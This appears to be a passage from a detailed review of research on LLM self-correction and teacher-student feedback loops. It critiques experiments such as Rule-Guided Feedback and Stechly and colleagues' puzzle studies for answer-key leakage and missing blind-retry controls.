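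Restarting from the true mistake corrected between 18% and 44% of solutions that had ended in a wrong answer, depending on the task, while restarting from a random step corrected between 5% and 22%. The difference on individual tasks ranged from 7 to 24 percentage points. This probably understates the value of knowing where the mistake is, because a random choice often hits the mistake in a solution of only five steps. Even with the true location, most of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so "can correct them" in the title overstates the result.

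The procedure also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, by rewriting a faulty step in a solution that had reached the correct answer anyway. On the task of tracking objects as they change places, Tyen and colleagues calculate that the procedure would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

They also simulated a teacher that sometimes pointed to the wrong step. For most tasks, the gains on wrong answers exceeded the losses on right ones once the teacher found the correct location about 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 found it only 52.9% of the time.

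### A verdict, an answer and a critique compared

Zhang and colleagues compared three levels of feedback as groundwork for a training method called Critique-GRPO. They had three models, each already trained with reinforcement learning on 4,000 mathematics problems, attempt every problem four times, and kept only the problems on which all four attempts failed. The model then revised each failed attempt once, after one of three kinds of feedback: a statement that the solution was incorrect, that statement plus the correct answer, or a step-by-step critique by GPT-4o.

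The paper's main measure is the percentage of revisions that were correct, but it counts only attempts for which GPT-4o produced a usable critique. GPT-4o did so for 60% of failed attempts by the first model below and 50% by the second. Multiplying the percentage of correct revisions by the percentage of failed attempts with a usable critique gives the share of all failed attempts that the model corrected after a critique. This share is a fairer comparison with feedback that was always available. The last column counts a problem as solved if at least one of its four revisions was correct.

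| Student | Feedback | Corrected, where feedback was usable | Corrected, of all failed attempts | Problems with at least one correct revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Verdict | 2.1% | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| | Verdict and answer | 2.0% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| | Critique | 36.5% | 21.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdict | 3.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| | Verdict and answer | 3.7% | 3.7% | 10.7% |
| | Critique | 10.6% | 5.3% | 20.0% |

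For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the critique was about ten times as effective as the verdict even after the adjustment. The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, showed a similar pattern. For Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, the advantage was much smaller. It had failed on only 150 problems, and it produced 32 corrected attempts out of 600 with critiques, compared with 20 with verdicts and 22 with answers.

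Extra attempts can't explain the critique's advantage, because the students given only a verdict had at least as many. The experiment didn't test blind retries, but on open problems, retrying with only a verdict is close to retrying blind.

A more serious possibility is that the critiques leaked the answer. GPT-4o's prompt included the correct answer and no instruction to withhold it. The paper's sample critique, about a sphere inside a cone, ends by stating that the correct final answer is 7/25. The critique condition therefore at least sometimes provided the answer along with an explanation.

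The middle condition, in which students received the verdict and the answer, seems to count against this explanation. These students did no better than those that received only the verdict, although they could have copied the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an answer without an explanation offers little guidance. But a student may ignore a bare answer and still use one that follows a plausible argument.

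The paper's example of a successful revision suggests that this can happen. The student repeats its mistake and again finds that the tangent of the angle is 1. In the last line, it replaces this value with 3/4, without deriving it, and arrives at 7/25. The automatic check compared only the final answer, so it marked the revision correct. To find out how much the explanation contributed, the researchers would have to rerun the comparison with the answer removed from the critiques.

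## The Rule-Guided Feedback experiment of 2025

In March 2025, Diallo and colleagues at University College London published a test of the complete loop, which they call Rule-Guided Feedback. GPT-4's accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points over direct prompting on each of five tasks. The contribution of the rules and the guidance is much less clear, because the teacher's prompt contained the correct answer on four of the tasks.

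### How the loop ran

GPT-4 played both roles. The researchers set its temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, to zero. Both the student and the teacher received the model-written rules for the task. A run went like this:

1. The student read the task and the rules, then either gave an answer or asked a clarifying question.
2. For sonnets, a program checked the answer and passed its finding to the teacher, because GPT-4 could not reliably judge rhymes or count syllables.
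3. The teacher replied "Valid Solution" or "Invalid Solution". If the answer was invalid, the teacher also named the broken rule and gave some guidance, under instructions not to reveal the answer. If the student had asked a question, the teacher answered it.
4. The run ended when the teacher accepted an answer or after five turns.

The student could ask questions only in the first three turns. The prompts include an instruction, evidently for the later turns, to guess the exact answer "from now on". In chess, this instruction also directs the student not to repeat its mistakes.

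The five tasks were:

- Checkmate-in-One (250 puzzles). The student reads the moves of a chess game and gives the next move, which must be checkmate.
- Penguins in a Table (149 questions). The student answers questions about a small table of penguins' ages, heights and weights.
- Sonnet writing (250 prompts). The student writes a Shakespearean sonnet that includes three given words.
- GSM8K (1,319 problems). The student solves grade-school word problems.
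- StrategyQA (2,290 questions). The student answers yes or no to a question that depends on facts it doesn't state, such as whether the square of hydrogen's atomic number exceeds the number of Spice Girls.

Diallo and colleagues compared the loop with direct prompting and four other methods. Step-by-step prompting adds "Let's think step by step" to the question. Expert prompting has the model describe a suitable expert and then answer in that role. In meta-prompting, which Suzgun and Kalai introduced in *Meta-Prompting* (2024), one copy of the model splits up the task, sends the parts to fresh copies of itself in expert roles, and combines their replies. The fourth is a version of Tree of Thoughts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the loop's figures are averages over three runs.

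| Task | Direct | Step by step | Expert | Meta-prompting | Tree of Thoughts | Full loop | Lead over best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.4 | 32.8 | 39.6 | 57.2 | 49.2 | 62.6 | 5.4 |
| Penguins | 71.1 | 73.6 | 75.8 | 88.6 | 84.2 | 97.1 | 8.5 |
| Sonnets | 62.0 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 79.6 | 68.4 | 89.4 | 9.8 |
| GSM8K | 51.0 | 86.2 | 88.0 | 89.5 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 3.0 |
| StrategyQA | 73.0 | 82.1 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 94.9 | 11.5 |

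The paper's conclusion gives average gains of 26.5% over direct prompting and 7.9% over the best competing method. These figures are percentage points and are averaged over only the first three tasks.

### Removing parts of the loop

Diallo and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it matters. They report the effects as percentages but don't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes.

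When the student could not ask clarifying questions, accuracy fell by 15% on average, with the largest drop in chess. But a table in the appendix makes this result hard to interpret. Its caption describes average output length in tokens, yet the first row, for the loop without a teacher, contains the direct-prompting accuracies for chess, penguins and sonnets (36.4, 71.1 and 62.0). The next row, for the loop without clarifying questions, contains 41.4, 81.7 and 97.1. If these are also accuracies, removing the questions lowered accuracy by 21 points in chess and 15 on penguins but raised it by almost 8 on sonnets. The paper reports a drop on every task, so at least one of these numbers is probably a mistake.

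The second ablation removed the outside check by code. Without it, the teacher judged answers 8.5% less accurately and missed 12% more rule violations. Diallo and colleagues describe this as an effect across tasks, but according to the appendix they used the code check specifically for sonnets, and they mention it only in the sonnet prompt. The result is plausible for sonnets, where GPT-4 had trouble judging the form, but it is hard to see what the researchers could have removed from the other tasks.

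The third ablation varied the limit on rounds. Most successful runs finished within three rounds, and a limit of five did 13% better than a limit of one. Allowing more than five added less than 1%. Chess benefited most from the early rounds, improving 22% between one and three.

The loop's average lead over direct prompting on the first three tasks was 26.5 points. If going from one round to five added 13 points, about half of that lead was already there after one round. If the 13% is a relative change, the share is nearly two thirds. In the first round the student has the rules and a more elaborate prompt, but little or no feedback. In chess, for instance, the prompt casts the student as an expert player and tells it to write out the position of every piece before choosing a move. Much of the average gain may therefore come from a better first prompt, although this explains less of the gain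 in chess.

Successful runs on the Penguins task averaged only 0.4 corrective exchanges, compared with 2.3 for chess. The teacher must therefore have accepted the first answer in at least 60% of the successful Penguins runs.

### A chess puzzle and a penguin question

The paper prints several conversations in full or in part. In the chess example, White has to find checkmate on move 15, and the correct move is to capture the bishop on e7 with the queen.

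The student first proposed moving a knight to f6. The teacher replied that this was not checkmate and that it broke rule 3. The student then asked whether the board had any pieces besides those involved in the listed moves. After the teacher answered, the student proposed capturing the knight on d7 with the queen. The teacher said the move was legal but the king could escape to other squares, and again cited rule 3. The student then proposed the correct capture on e7.

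Rule 3 requires the move to be checkmate, which is the goal of the puzzle, so citing it gave the student no information beyond the verdict. The remark about escape squares was true and might have helped, but it left out the simpler objection that Black's king could take the queen.

The student may well have reached the right move by elimination. Checkmate is a kind of check, and only seven legal moves in this position give check, including all three that the student proposed. A player who tried those seven in random order would find the checkmate within three attempts 43% of the time.

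In the simpler penguin example, Bernard is 5 years old, Louis 7, Gwen 8 and Vincent 9, and the question asks for the second youngest. The student answered Vincent, who is the oldest. The teacher rejected this and told the student to compare the ages and work out their order. When the student asked how to order them, the teacher told it to list the penguins from youngest to oldest and then read off the position it needed.

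After this advice, the student only had to sort four numbers, but it answered Gwen, who is third. The teacher rejected that too and told the student to compare the ages accurately, citing rules 5 and 7, which require this. The student then answered Louis, and the teacher accepted.

If the explanation had worked, the student should have been right on its second attempt. It succeeded only after another rejection, which came with a reminder that added nothing to the earlier explanation. Louis was the third different name it had tried out of four, and trying three of the four names at random would include the right one 75% of the time.

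Diallo and colleagues include these conversations as illustrations, and two examples can't show how the student usually behaved. But in both, a student that learned nothing from the advice and only avoided rejected answers would have had a good chance of succeeding as quickly.

### A teacher with the answer key

In the main text, Diallo and colleagues say that the teacher evaluates an answer using the rules, the conversation so far and, on some tasks, the result from an outside program. On every task except sonnets, the prompts in the appendix also give the teacher the correct answer, with an instruction not to reveal it. The chess prompt, for example, instructs the teacher to compare the student's move with the correct move.

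Huang and colleagues complained about this problem in their 2023 paper on self-correction. They said some earlier researchers had mentioned only in less prominent sections of their papers that they used correct answers, or had not made clear that their methods relied on outside feedback.

A teacher with the answer key can judge an answer without checking the rules, and two of the printed conversations suggest that GPT-4 did so. In one, about a GSM8K problem in which a woman sells her ducks' eggs, the student's entire reply was "$18". This broke the rules, which require each step to be labeled and all intermediate work to be shown, but the teacher accepted the reply and praised the student for following the correct sequence of operations.

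The other is the question about hydrogen and the Spice Girls. The student answered no in a single sentence that restated the question. The rules for StrategyQA require the student to explain its reasoning, justify the answer and say how confident it is. The teacher again accepted the reply and credited the student with "explicitly stating the underlying reasoning steps", though the teacher had supplied those steps itself. In both cases the answer was right but the reply broke the rules, so the teacher's verdict must have depended on the answer.

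The answer key also determines when the loop stops, which can improve accuracy a lot even if the feedback is poor. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 criticize and revise its own answers to the 100 multi-document questions from the Reflexion experiment. Accuracy rose from 49% to 59% when the researchers used the correct answers to stop the loop, but fell to 43% after two rounds without them. The same model wrote the critiques in both conditions, so the 16-point difference came from leaving answers alone once they were right.

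The effect of the answer key is clearest on StrategyQA. Because its questions are yes/no, a student that starts at 73% and switches whenever the teacher rejects its answer would reach 100% on the second attempt without any guidance, provided the teacher's verdicts are reliable. The loop reached 94.9%, 11.5 points ahead of the best rival but about 5 points below this simple strategy.

That shortfall is about 117 questions out of 2,290. On each, either the teacher failed to reject a wrong answer that it could have compared with the key, or the student failed to settle on the only answer left. In their discussion of limitations, Diallo and colleagues say that the student sometimes kept its answer after the teacher had corrected it, even though the whole conversation was in its prompt. They add that the loop depends on the teacher's ability to understand the problem, find the mistake and explain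 it as a broken rule. They do not list the teacher's access to the answers as a limitation.

The answer key may also have changed the guidance. *SocraticPO* (2026), which describes a way of training models through a teacher's guidance, found that a teacher with the correct answer may leak hints, and may also stop diagnosing the student's reasoning and work backward from the answer. But a teacher that followed its instructions well could use the answer to give better guidance. Diallo and colleagues don't report how often the answer leaked, so it's hard to say which description fits GPT-4 in their experiment. Neither the chess teacher nor the penguin teacher named the answer in the conversations above.

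### Weak baselines

The largest gain in the table, 42 points on GSM8K, comes mostly from a low starting point. GPT-4 scored 51.0% with direct prompting, but 86.2% when Diallo and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Huang and colleagues had measured 95.5% for a single attempt by GPT-4 on a sample of 200 of the same problems, using a prompt that asked it to explain its reasoning.

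The 51.0% probably comes from answers without any working. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on GSM8K both ways. It scored 43.8% when told to answer directly and 90.9% when it wrote out the steps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reports a similar gap for the later model GPT-4o, which scored 58.8% without working and 95.8% with it. The 51.0% falls between the two scores without working.

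Suzgun and Kalai's results make the low score seem an even less plausible measure of ordinary prompting. They tested GPT-4 on GSM8K problems translated into ten languages, including Bengali and Swahili, and it averaged 84.4% with a plain prompt. It is therefore fairer to compare the loop's 93.1% with a single attempt that includes working. The loop gains about 7 points over Diallo and colleagues' own step-by-step score, but nothing over Huang and colleagues' figure. Huang and colleagues used a small sample and perhaps a different version of GPT-4, so their score is too close to the loop's to show that the loop did any harm.

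Direct prompting was also at a disadvantage on all five tasks because the student did not receive the rules. Diallo and colleagues conclude that explicit rules and guidelines significantly improve performance, but they did not test giving the student the rules in a single prompt, without a teacher. Huang and colleagues had warned that if the first prompt leaves out a requirement and the feedback supplies it, an improvement may show only that the first prompt was incomplete. They recommended putting as much effort into the initial prompt as into the feedback.

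Some of the baselines also seem to come from an earlier paper. For chess and sonnets, the scores for direct, step-by-step, expert and meta-prompting are identical to those Suzgun and Kalai published in January 2024. Eight exact matches are very unlikely if Diallo and colleagues ran the tests again. Reusing published results is common, but GPT-4 changed over time, and Suzgun and Kalai used a particular version with a longer context window. If the feedback loop ran on a different version, part of its lead on these two tasks could come from the model rather than the feedback method.

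The Tree of Thoughts baseline was a weaker version of the original method. In the original, which Yao and colleagues tested on the Game of 24, a program calls the model many times to propose next steps and rate partial solutions, so that it can pursue the promising ones and abandon the rest. Diallo and colleagues instead used one prompt to have GPT-4 imagine three experts who each write down a step, share it with the group, and leave if they realize they are wrong. They list this as a method that uses multiple queries, but they requested the whole discussion in a single reply. This baseline was still the loop's strongest competitor on GSM8K and StrategyQA, though it had one attempt and no answer key, while the loop had up to five turns and a teacher with the key.

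None of the competing methods allowed repeated attempts with a teacher that knew the answer, and this could matter in chess. If every attempt at a puzzle had an independent 36.4% chance of success, a student would solve about 60% of the puzzles within two attempts and 74% within three. Real attempts are not independent, because some puzzles are harder than others and a model at temperature zero tends to repeat itself, so the true figures would be lower. Even so, a score of 62.6% after up to five turns is not obviously better than what the student would have scored if told only that its answers were wrong.

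Meta-prompting comes closest to a fair comparison with the loop in chess, since it also uses several calls and has one copy of the model check another's move. It averaged about three and a half rounds per puzzle when a Python interpreter was available, and it scored 57.2% with no access to the answer. The loop's lead of 5.4 points is 13 or 14 puzzles out of 250. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain much of the difference, and the loop's access to the answer key could explain the rest.

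### What the experiment does support

The best-supported result is that GPT-4 gave more correct answers with the full teacher-student setup than with a single plain prompt. This would be useful wherever a comparable check is available. For chess, ordinary chess software could replace the answer key, though the teacher's explanations might be worse because GPT-4 would no longer know which move was correct. No such program exists for StrategyQA, and anyone who already had the answers would not need to ask the student. The same problem applies to questions like those in GSM8K outside a benchmark.

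The sonnet result does not depend on an answer key, because there is no single correct sonnet. The teacher worked from the rules and the program's finding, which would be available to anyone who wanted a sonnet. The rise from 62.0% to 89.4% is therefore the best evidence in the paper for the loop as Diallo and colleagues describe it. But the comparison does not include a student that gets the same number of attempts without a critique, so the result supports checking and retrying more strongly than it supports the teacher's advice.

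In chess, 37% of the puzzles remained unsolved after up to five turns with a teacher that knew the correct move. These failures and the StrategyQA errors show that giving the teacher the answer did not guarantee success. The fault may have been in the guidance or in the student's use of it.

Three extra conditions would separate most of the explanations. In the first, the student would get the full first prompt, including the rules, and a single attempt. In the second, it would get up to five attempts and be told only that its answer was wrong after each failure. In the third, the teacher would give its usual critiques without having seen the answer. The gain from the first condition to the second would measure the value of retrying with only that feedback. Comparing the original loop with the second condition would show what the guidance added, including any leaks of the answer, and comparing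 it with the third would show how much the results depended on the teacher having the answer.

The experiment appears to have no published replication. The closest later test is the 2026 study by Cupiał and colleagues. It used different tasks and open models, but it included a control that Diallo and colleagues lacked, in which the student saw its earlier attempts and tried again without teacher feedback. On olympiad mathematics, students in this control gained an average of 20.7 percentage points from up to ten attempts. Students gained 24.7 points when the same model also acted as the teacher, without access to the answer, and 36.9 points with the best available teacher for each student.

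GPT-4 was both teacher and student in Diallo and colleagues' experiment, so the middle figure is the closest match. Most of that gain came without any feedback. The match is imperfect because the teacher had the answer key on four of the five tasks, which may have made it a better teacher than a model working from the student's attempt alone.

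## Whether puzzles are solved by advice or by extra attempts

Researchers can use puzzles to separate the value of advice from the value of extra attempts, because a program can check a student's answers just as easily whether or not the student gets advice. In a blind-retry control, the student receives the original prompt again after each failure, with no record of its earlier answers, until the checker accepts one or the attempts run out. The feedback-specific gain is the score with feedback minus the score in this control. Diallo and colleagues' chess experiment lacked this control, as do several later studies.

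### What extra attempts are worth

Suppose a student solves a puzzle with probability p on every attempt, its attempts are independent, and a sound checker stops the loop at the first correct answer. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of success within n rounds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A student with a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt would have a 67% chance of solving it within five attempts and a 96% chance within 15, even if it learned nothing from its failures.

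An imperfect checker lowers the maximum accuracy that extra attempts can reach. More rounds make the checker more likely to accept an answer, but by the earlier formula, the share of accepted answers that are correct does not depend on the number of rounds. If the same student has a checker that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, only 69% of the accepted answers will be correct, however long the loop runs.

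Without a checker, the student revises its correct answers along with its wrong ones. Let r be the chance that a revision repairs a wrong answer, and c the chance that it spoils a correct one. If accuracy is A before a round, it is A(1 − c) + (1 − A)r afterward. Accuracy stops changing when repairs and losses balance, which happens at

r / (r + c)

With r = 0.20 and c = 0.05, the limit is 80%. Over three rounds, a student that starts at 50% rises to 67%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 84%, so the same loop can help a weak student and harm a strong one. Tyen and colleagues' figures for the object-tracking task correspond to r of about 0.44 and c of about 0.07. If those rates stayed constant, accuracy would settle near 87%.

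A sound checker sets c to zero, because the loop never revises a correct answer, and the limit becomes 100%.

### GPT-4 on four puzzles

In 2023, Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 graph-coloring problems with 10 to 17 points each. It solved 16 in a single attempt. When a program checked its colorings and let it try again for up to 15 rounds, it solved nearly 40. The score was about the same whether the program reported only that the coloring was wrong, named one pair of connected points that shared a color, or listed every such pair. The researchers then dropped the feedback and sampled 15 separate answers to the original prompt, and the program found a correct coloring among them for 40 of the problems.

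In 2024, Stechly and colleagues extended the comparison to the Game of 24, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, again with 100 puzzles of each kind. In the feedback conditions, the prompt contained every earlier attempt and the comments on it. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Puzzle | Single attempt | Self-critique | Binary feedback | First error named | All errors named | 15 blind samples | 25 blind samples |
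|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Feedback scored 2, 3 and 6 points lower than 15 blind samples in graph coloring and showed no clear gain in Mystery Blocksworld. In the Game of 24, it scored 8 to 10 points higher, but chance could produce a gap of that size with only 100 puzzles, and binary feedback accounted for most of it.

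Blind samples are also much cheaper, because the prompt never grows. The researchers estimated that Tree of Thoughts, which solved 74% of Game of 24 puzzles, cost about as much per puzzle as 150 ordinary chain-of-thought prompts. GPT-4 solved 70% with 150 blind samples and a program to check them.

The extra attempts helped only because there was a reliable way to choose among them. When the researchers took a majority vote over 15 samples instead, the scores were 6%, 14%, 42% and 4%, almost the same as for a single attempt.

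Self-critique failed mainly because GPT-4 checked answers badly. In the Game of 24, its error rates imply that only about 29% of the expressions it accepted would be correct. Telling it to reason step by step before giving a verdict cut its false acceptance rate to 0.2%, which raises that share to 96%. The self-critique loop's score rose from 3% to 32%, close to what a sound checker achieved. The same change did little for the other three puzzles, where checking improved less. In graph coloring, GPT-4 still rejected 60% of correct answers even with reasoning, and the loop solved none of the 100 problems.

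The 2023 experiment also accidentally tested bad advice, because GPT-4's comments on its own colorings were often false. If a program had stopped each self-critique run at the first correct coloring, the score would have been 40%, at least as high as the score with true comments.

### Why 15 attempts gave 40% instead of 93%

The formula for independent attempts badly overestimates what blind retries achieved:

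| Puzzle | Single attempt | 15 attempts, predicted | 15 attempts, observed | 25 attempts, predicted | 25 attempts, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% | 72% | 42% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 93% | 40% | 99% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | over 99% | 68% | over 99% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 46% | 9% | 64% | 14% |

The main reason is that some puzzles are harder than others. An average of 16% could mean that GPT-4 has a 16% chance on every graph, or that it has a 40% chance on 40 of the graphs and none on the other 60. A single attempt at each graph would solve 16 in either case, but in the second case 15 attempts would solve 40 and further attempts would add nothing. The correct calculation averages 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over the puzzles, where pᵢ is the student's chance on puzzle i. For more than one attempt, the result is lower than the figure calculated from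 the average p, unless every puzzle is equally hard.

Temperature may also have contributed. The researchers drew the blind samples at a temperature of 1, while GPT-4's single attempts at graph coloring in 2023 used a temperature of zero, so each sample may have been less accurate than the single attempt. But temperature can't be the whole explanation, because a constant 3.3% chance of success per attempt would give 40% after 15 attempts and 57% after 25, and the observed score after 25 was 44%. In the Game of 24, a constant 2.2% fits the results for both 15 and 25 attempts but predicts 96% after 150, when the actual score was 70%.

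The accuracy of a single attempt doesn't show how much blind retries would help. To measure that, researchers have to run blind retries as a control, using the same puzzles, model and number of attempts as in the runs with advice.

### The Blocksworld exception

Stechly and colleagues concluded that the gains came largely "just from having enough guesses and a sound verifier". They also wrote that the three levels of feedback differed very little, which is true for three of their puzzles but clearly false for Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. Blind sampling reached 68%, so the feedback itself added 19 points, too large a gain to attribute to chance.

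Binary feedback did 8 points worse than blind sampling in Blocksworld. If that difference is real, a history of failed plans hurt performance unless the program added some information about what was wrong with them.

The structure of the puzzle probably explains part of the exception. A Blocksworld plan is a sequence of moves. The program replays it and reports the first move that can't be carried out and which condition was unmet, such as the hand holding the block. All the moves before it are legal, so the student can keep them and work on the rest. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which identifying the first wrong step lets the student search one step at a time.

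A coloring has no such order. If two connected points are both red, changing one of them to blue removes that conflict but may create another with a neighbor that is already blue. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 almost always followed the advice, but the number of solved graphs did not change. It gave the two points in the named pair different colors 94% of the time, and did so equally often when the program deliberately named a pair that was already correct.

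Results from Mystery Blocksworld complicate this explanation. The program gave the same kind of report but in disguised words, so a move might be called "succumb" and require "pain". GPT-4 scored 8% when told the first error, about the same as with blind sampling. A precise report of a broken rule evidently helped only when GPT-4 already had some idea of how to repair the plan.

### Self-critique with a better check

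*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on these puzzles. The prompt included 16 solved examples, and the model could criticize and rewrite its plan up to ten times. Self-critique raised accuracy on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 85.5%, or to 89.3% when the model took a majority vote over five critiques. Accuracy reached 91.5% when a sound checker replaced the model's own judgment. On Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique with voting raised accuracy from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as the 37.3% achieved with the sound checker.

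These results contradict the older finding that self-critique on such puzzles barely works or does harm. The improvement depended heavily on how the model checked its plans. The critique prompt instructed it to look up the conditions for each move, verify that they held, and write out the resulting position before going on. On 1,000 slightly harder Blocksworld problems, the loop with the full instructions raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. Removing the definitions of the moves from the prompt lowered final accuracy to 74.4%. Removing the three-step procedure as well lowered it to 64.0%, and also removing the request to check each move lowered it to 57.5%.

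Calls to the model fell along with accuracy, from 6,100 with the full instructions to 3,400 with the most basic prompt. The loop stops when the model accepts a plan, so the model must have accepted plans earlier with the weaker prompts, many of them wrong. False acceptances were also the most common error with the better prompts.

*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) tested loops for editing the code behind technical drawings. It likewise found false acceptances especially harmful because they end the revision too early. Weaker students benefited mainly from informative feedback, while stronger ones benefited from accurate verdicts and from stopping at the right time.

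Bohnet and colleagues did not include a blind-retry control. Their baseline was a single plan, while the loop allowed up to 11. The experiment therefore shows that Gemini could recognize a good plan when it had written one, but not whether the written critiques helped it write one. To test that, the researchers could have sampled fresh plans from the original prompt, at a temperature above zero so that the plans differed, and used the same critique prompt only to accept or reject them.

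### Naming the error in newer puzzle loops

Orvalho, Alenyà and Manyà (2026), in *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku*, compared binary feedback with feedback that located the error. The student saw a picture of a Sudoku and proposed either one digit at a time or a complete grid. In one condition a program told it only that its answer was wrong. In the other, the program also listed the conflicting cells and marked them in red on the picture. Out of 200 puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved:

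- 45 with binary feedback and 73 with the conflicts named, when it proposed complete grids
- 21 with binary feedback and 44 with the conflicts named, when it proposed one digit at a time

Two smaller models also improved, though one of them gained only three puzzles on complete grids.

In this comparison, pointing out where the errors were helped more than only saying whether the answer was right. But the comparison didn't include fresh attempts without feedback, which might have done better than right-or-wrong feedback, as they did for GPT-4 in Blocksworld.

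The conflict list may also have revealed exactly which digits were wrong. The program looks for the largest set of the student's digits that fits into a valid grid. A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so if the program takes the printed clues into account, it rejects all the wrong digits and no correct ones. A student that kept every accepted digit and never repeated a rejected one in the same cell would then solve any puzzle in at most nine grids, without understanding anything else about Sudoku. GPT-5.5 still failed on 63.5% of the puzzles. Some of those runs may have reached the 30-minute limit per puzzle, but a student that used this feedback well should have solved many more.

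*GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback with plain retries. The student had to construct a network that met stated conditions, such as being a tree or having a certain density. With GPT-4o-mini as the student and three rounds, the average quality score was 0.749 for plain retries, 0.795 with a pass/fail verdict and 0.810 with the most detailed feedback. The verdict therefore accounted for three quarters of the gain over plain retries. But when the network had to resemble real ones from a particular field, such as chemistry, none of the 24 combinations of feedback and number of rounds made a difference. The researchers suggest that the student needed to look up facts about the field instead of trying again.

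Results are more mixed on the 8-puzzle, which involves sliding eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board until they are in order. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on 50 of these puzzles without access to code. A model that failed got up to three more attempts under each of three conditions. In the control, it was only shown the board again. In the second condition, it was also told what had gone wrong, such as an illegal move of tile 1. In the third, it was told the length of the shortest solution as well.

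GPT-5-Thinking had the best result, rising from 30% to 68% with the most detailed feedback and a prompt that demonstrated a search method. Its score rose with each level of feedback under that prompt, so the advice probably contributed. With a prompt that showed ordinary worked examples instead, its score fell as the feedback became more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini did no better with feedback than in the control, where each reached its best score of 18%.

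The student in this control received no comments, but it still benefited from the checker's knowledge of where the error was. Each new attempt began from the last legal position of the previous one, so the program discarded the illegal moves and kept the progress. The length of the shortest solution is also privileged information, because a program computed it by solving the puzzle.

Schepanowski and Ling also prevented the models from breaking rules by having them choose one move at a time from a list of legal moves, for up to 50 moves. No model solved any puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time. Following the rules and finding a solution were separate problems here.

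### A planning loop from November 2026

In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report one of the most recent gains from a sound checker. They tested 480 planning problems from eight domains, including Blocksworld, deliveries by truck and plane, and elevator scheduling. Students in most feedback loops get no special training, but here the researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B to write plans and another to repair them.

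A program replays each plan. If the plan fails, the program reports one of three causes:

- No action provides a condition that a later action or the goal requires.
- An action provides the condition, but too late.
- Another action cancels the condition before the plan needs it.

The second model then inserts, deletes, replaces or reorders actions, and the program checks the result.

Over three rounds, the share of solved problems rose from 81.7% to 85.2%, 88.3% and then 90.8%. The first plan failed on 88 problems, and the loop repaired 44 of them, with 17 in the first round, 15 in the second and 12 in the third. Each round repaired about one in five of the remaining failures.

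The study has no blind-retry control, so we can't tell whether the advice or the extra attempts solved the problems. If each fresh plan independently had a 20% chance of solving each of the 88 failed problems, three blind retries would solve about 43 of them, almost exactly as many as the loop did. We don't know whether the actual chance was near 20%. The researchers could have found out by sampling three more plans for each failed problem and running them through their existing checker.

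The experiments compared three ways of using the feedback. Editing the existing plan gained 9.2 points over three rounds. Rewriting the whole plan gained 6.7 points, or 7.3 if the model also rewrote its reasoning. All three methods received comparable feedback, so the difference of about 2 points, or 9 to 12 problems, reflects the method of revision and doesn't measure the value of the feedback.

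The timing of the gains is more suggestive. Rewriting gained more than editing in the first round and then quickly leveled off. Blind retries would produce the same pattern if problems differed in difficulty, because the easier ones would be solved first. Editing repaired problems at a steady rate, which is harder to explain that way, but that rate is based on very few problems.

Self-critique helped little in Liu and colleagues' baselines. Without special training, the same Qwen model solved 32.9% of the problems with chain-of-thought prompting, 34.8% when it revised its own plans, and 45.8% when it sampled several plans and took a vote. Revision and voting both used three outputs per problem, so the extra samples helped far more than the model's comments on its own work.

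### When a failed attempt makes the next one worse

*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) has the strictest recent control. It uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check completely. Li and Li selected problems that were hard for their two models, saved one failed proof for each, and varied what the next prompt contained. Every prompt included the theorem and an instruction to produce a complete and correct proof. The table counts the problems that each model solved in at least one of four new attempts.

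| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (137 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind retry) | 45 | 34 |
| Notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, the failed proof and an error message from a different problem | 27 | 12 |
| Notice and the error message, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
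| Notice and an error message from a different problem, without the proof | 47 | 32 |

Showing Qwen its failed proof cut the number of solved problems from 33 to 18. Adding the correct error message raised it to 40, while an error message from a different problem helped much less. But Qwen solved 45 problems when it simply started again, so the correct message had mostly repaired the damage done by showing the failed proof. Without the comparison to starting again, the feedback would appear to have more than doubled the number of problems solved.

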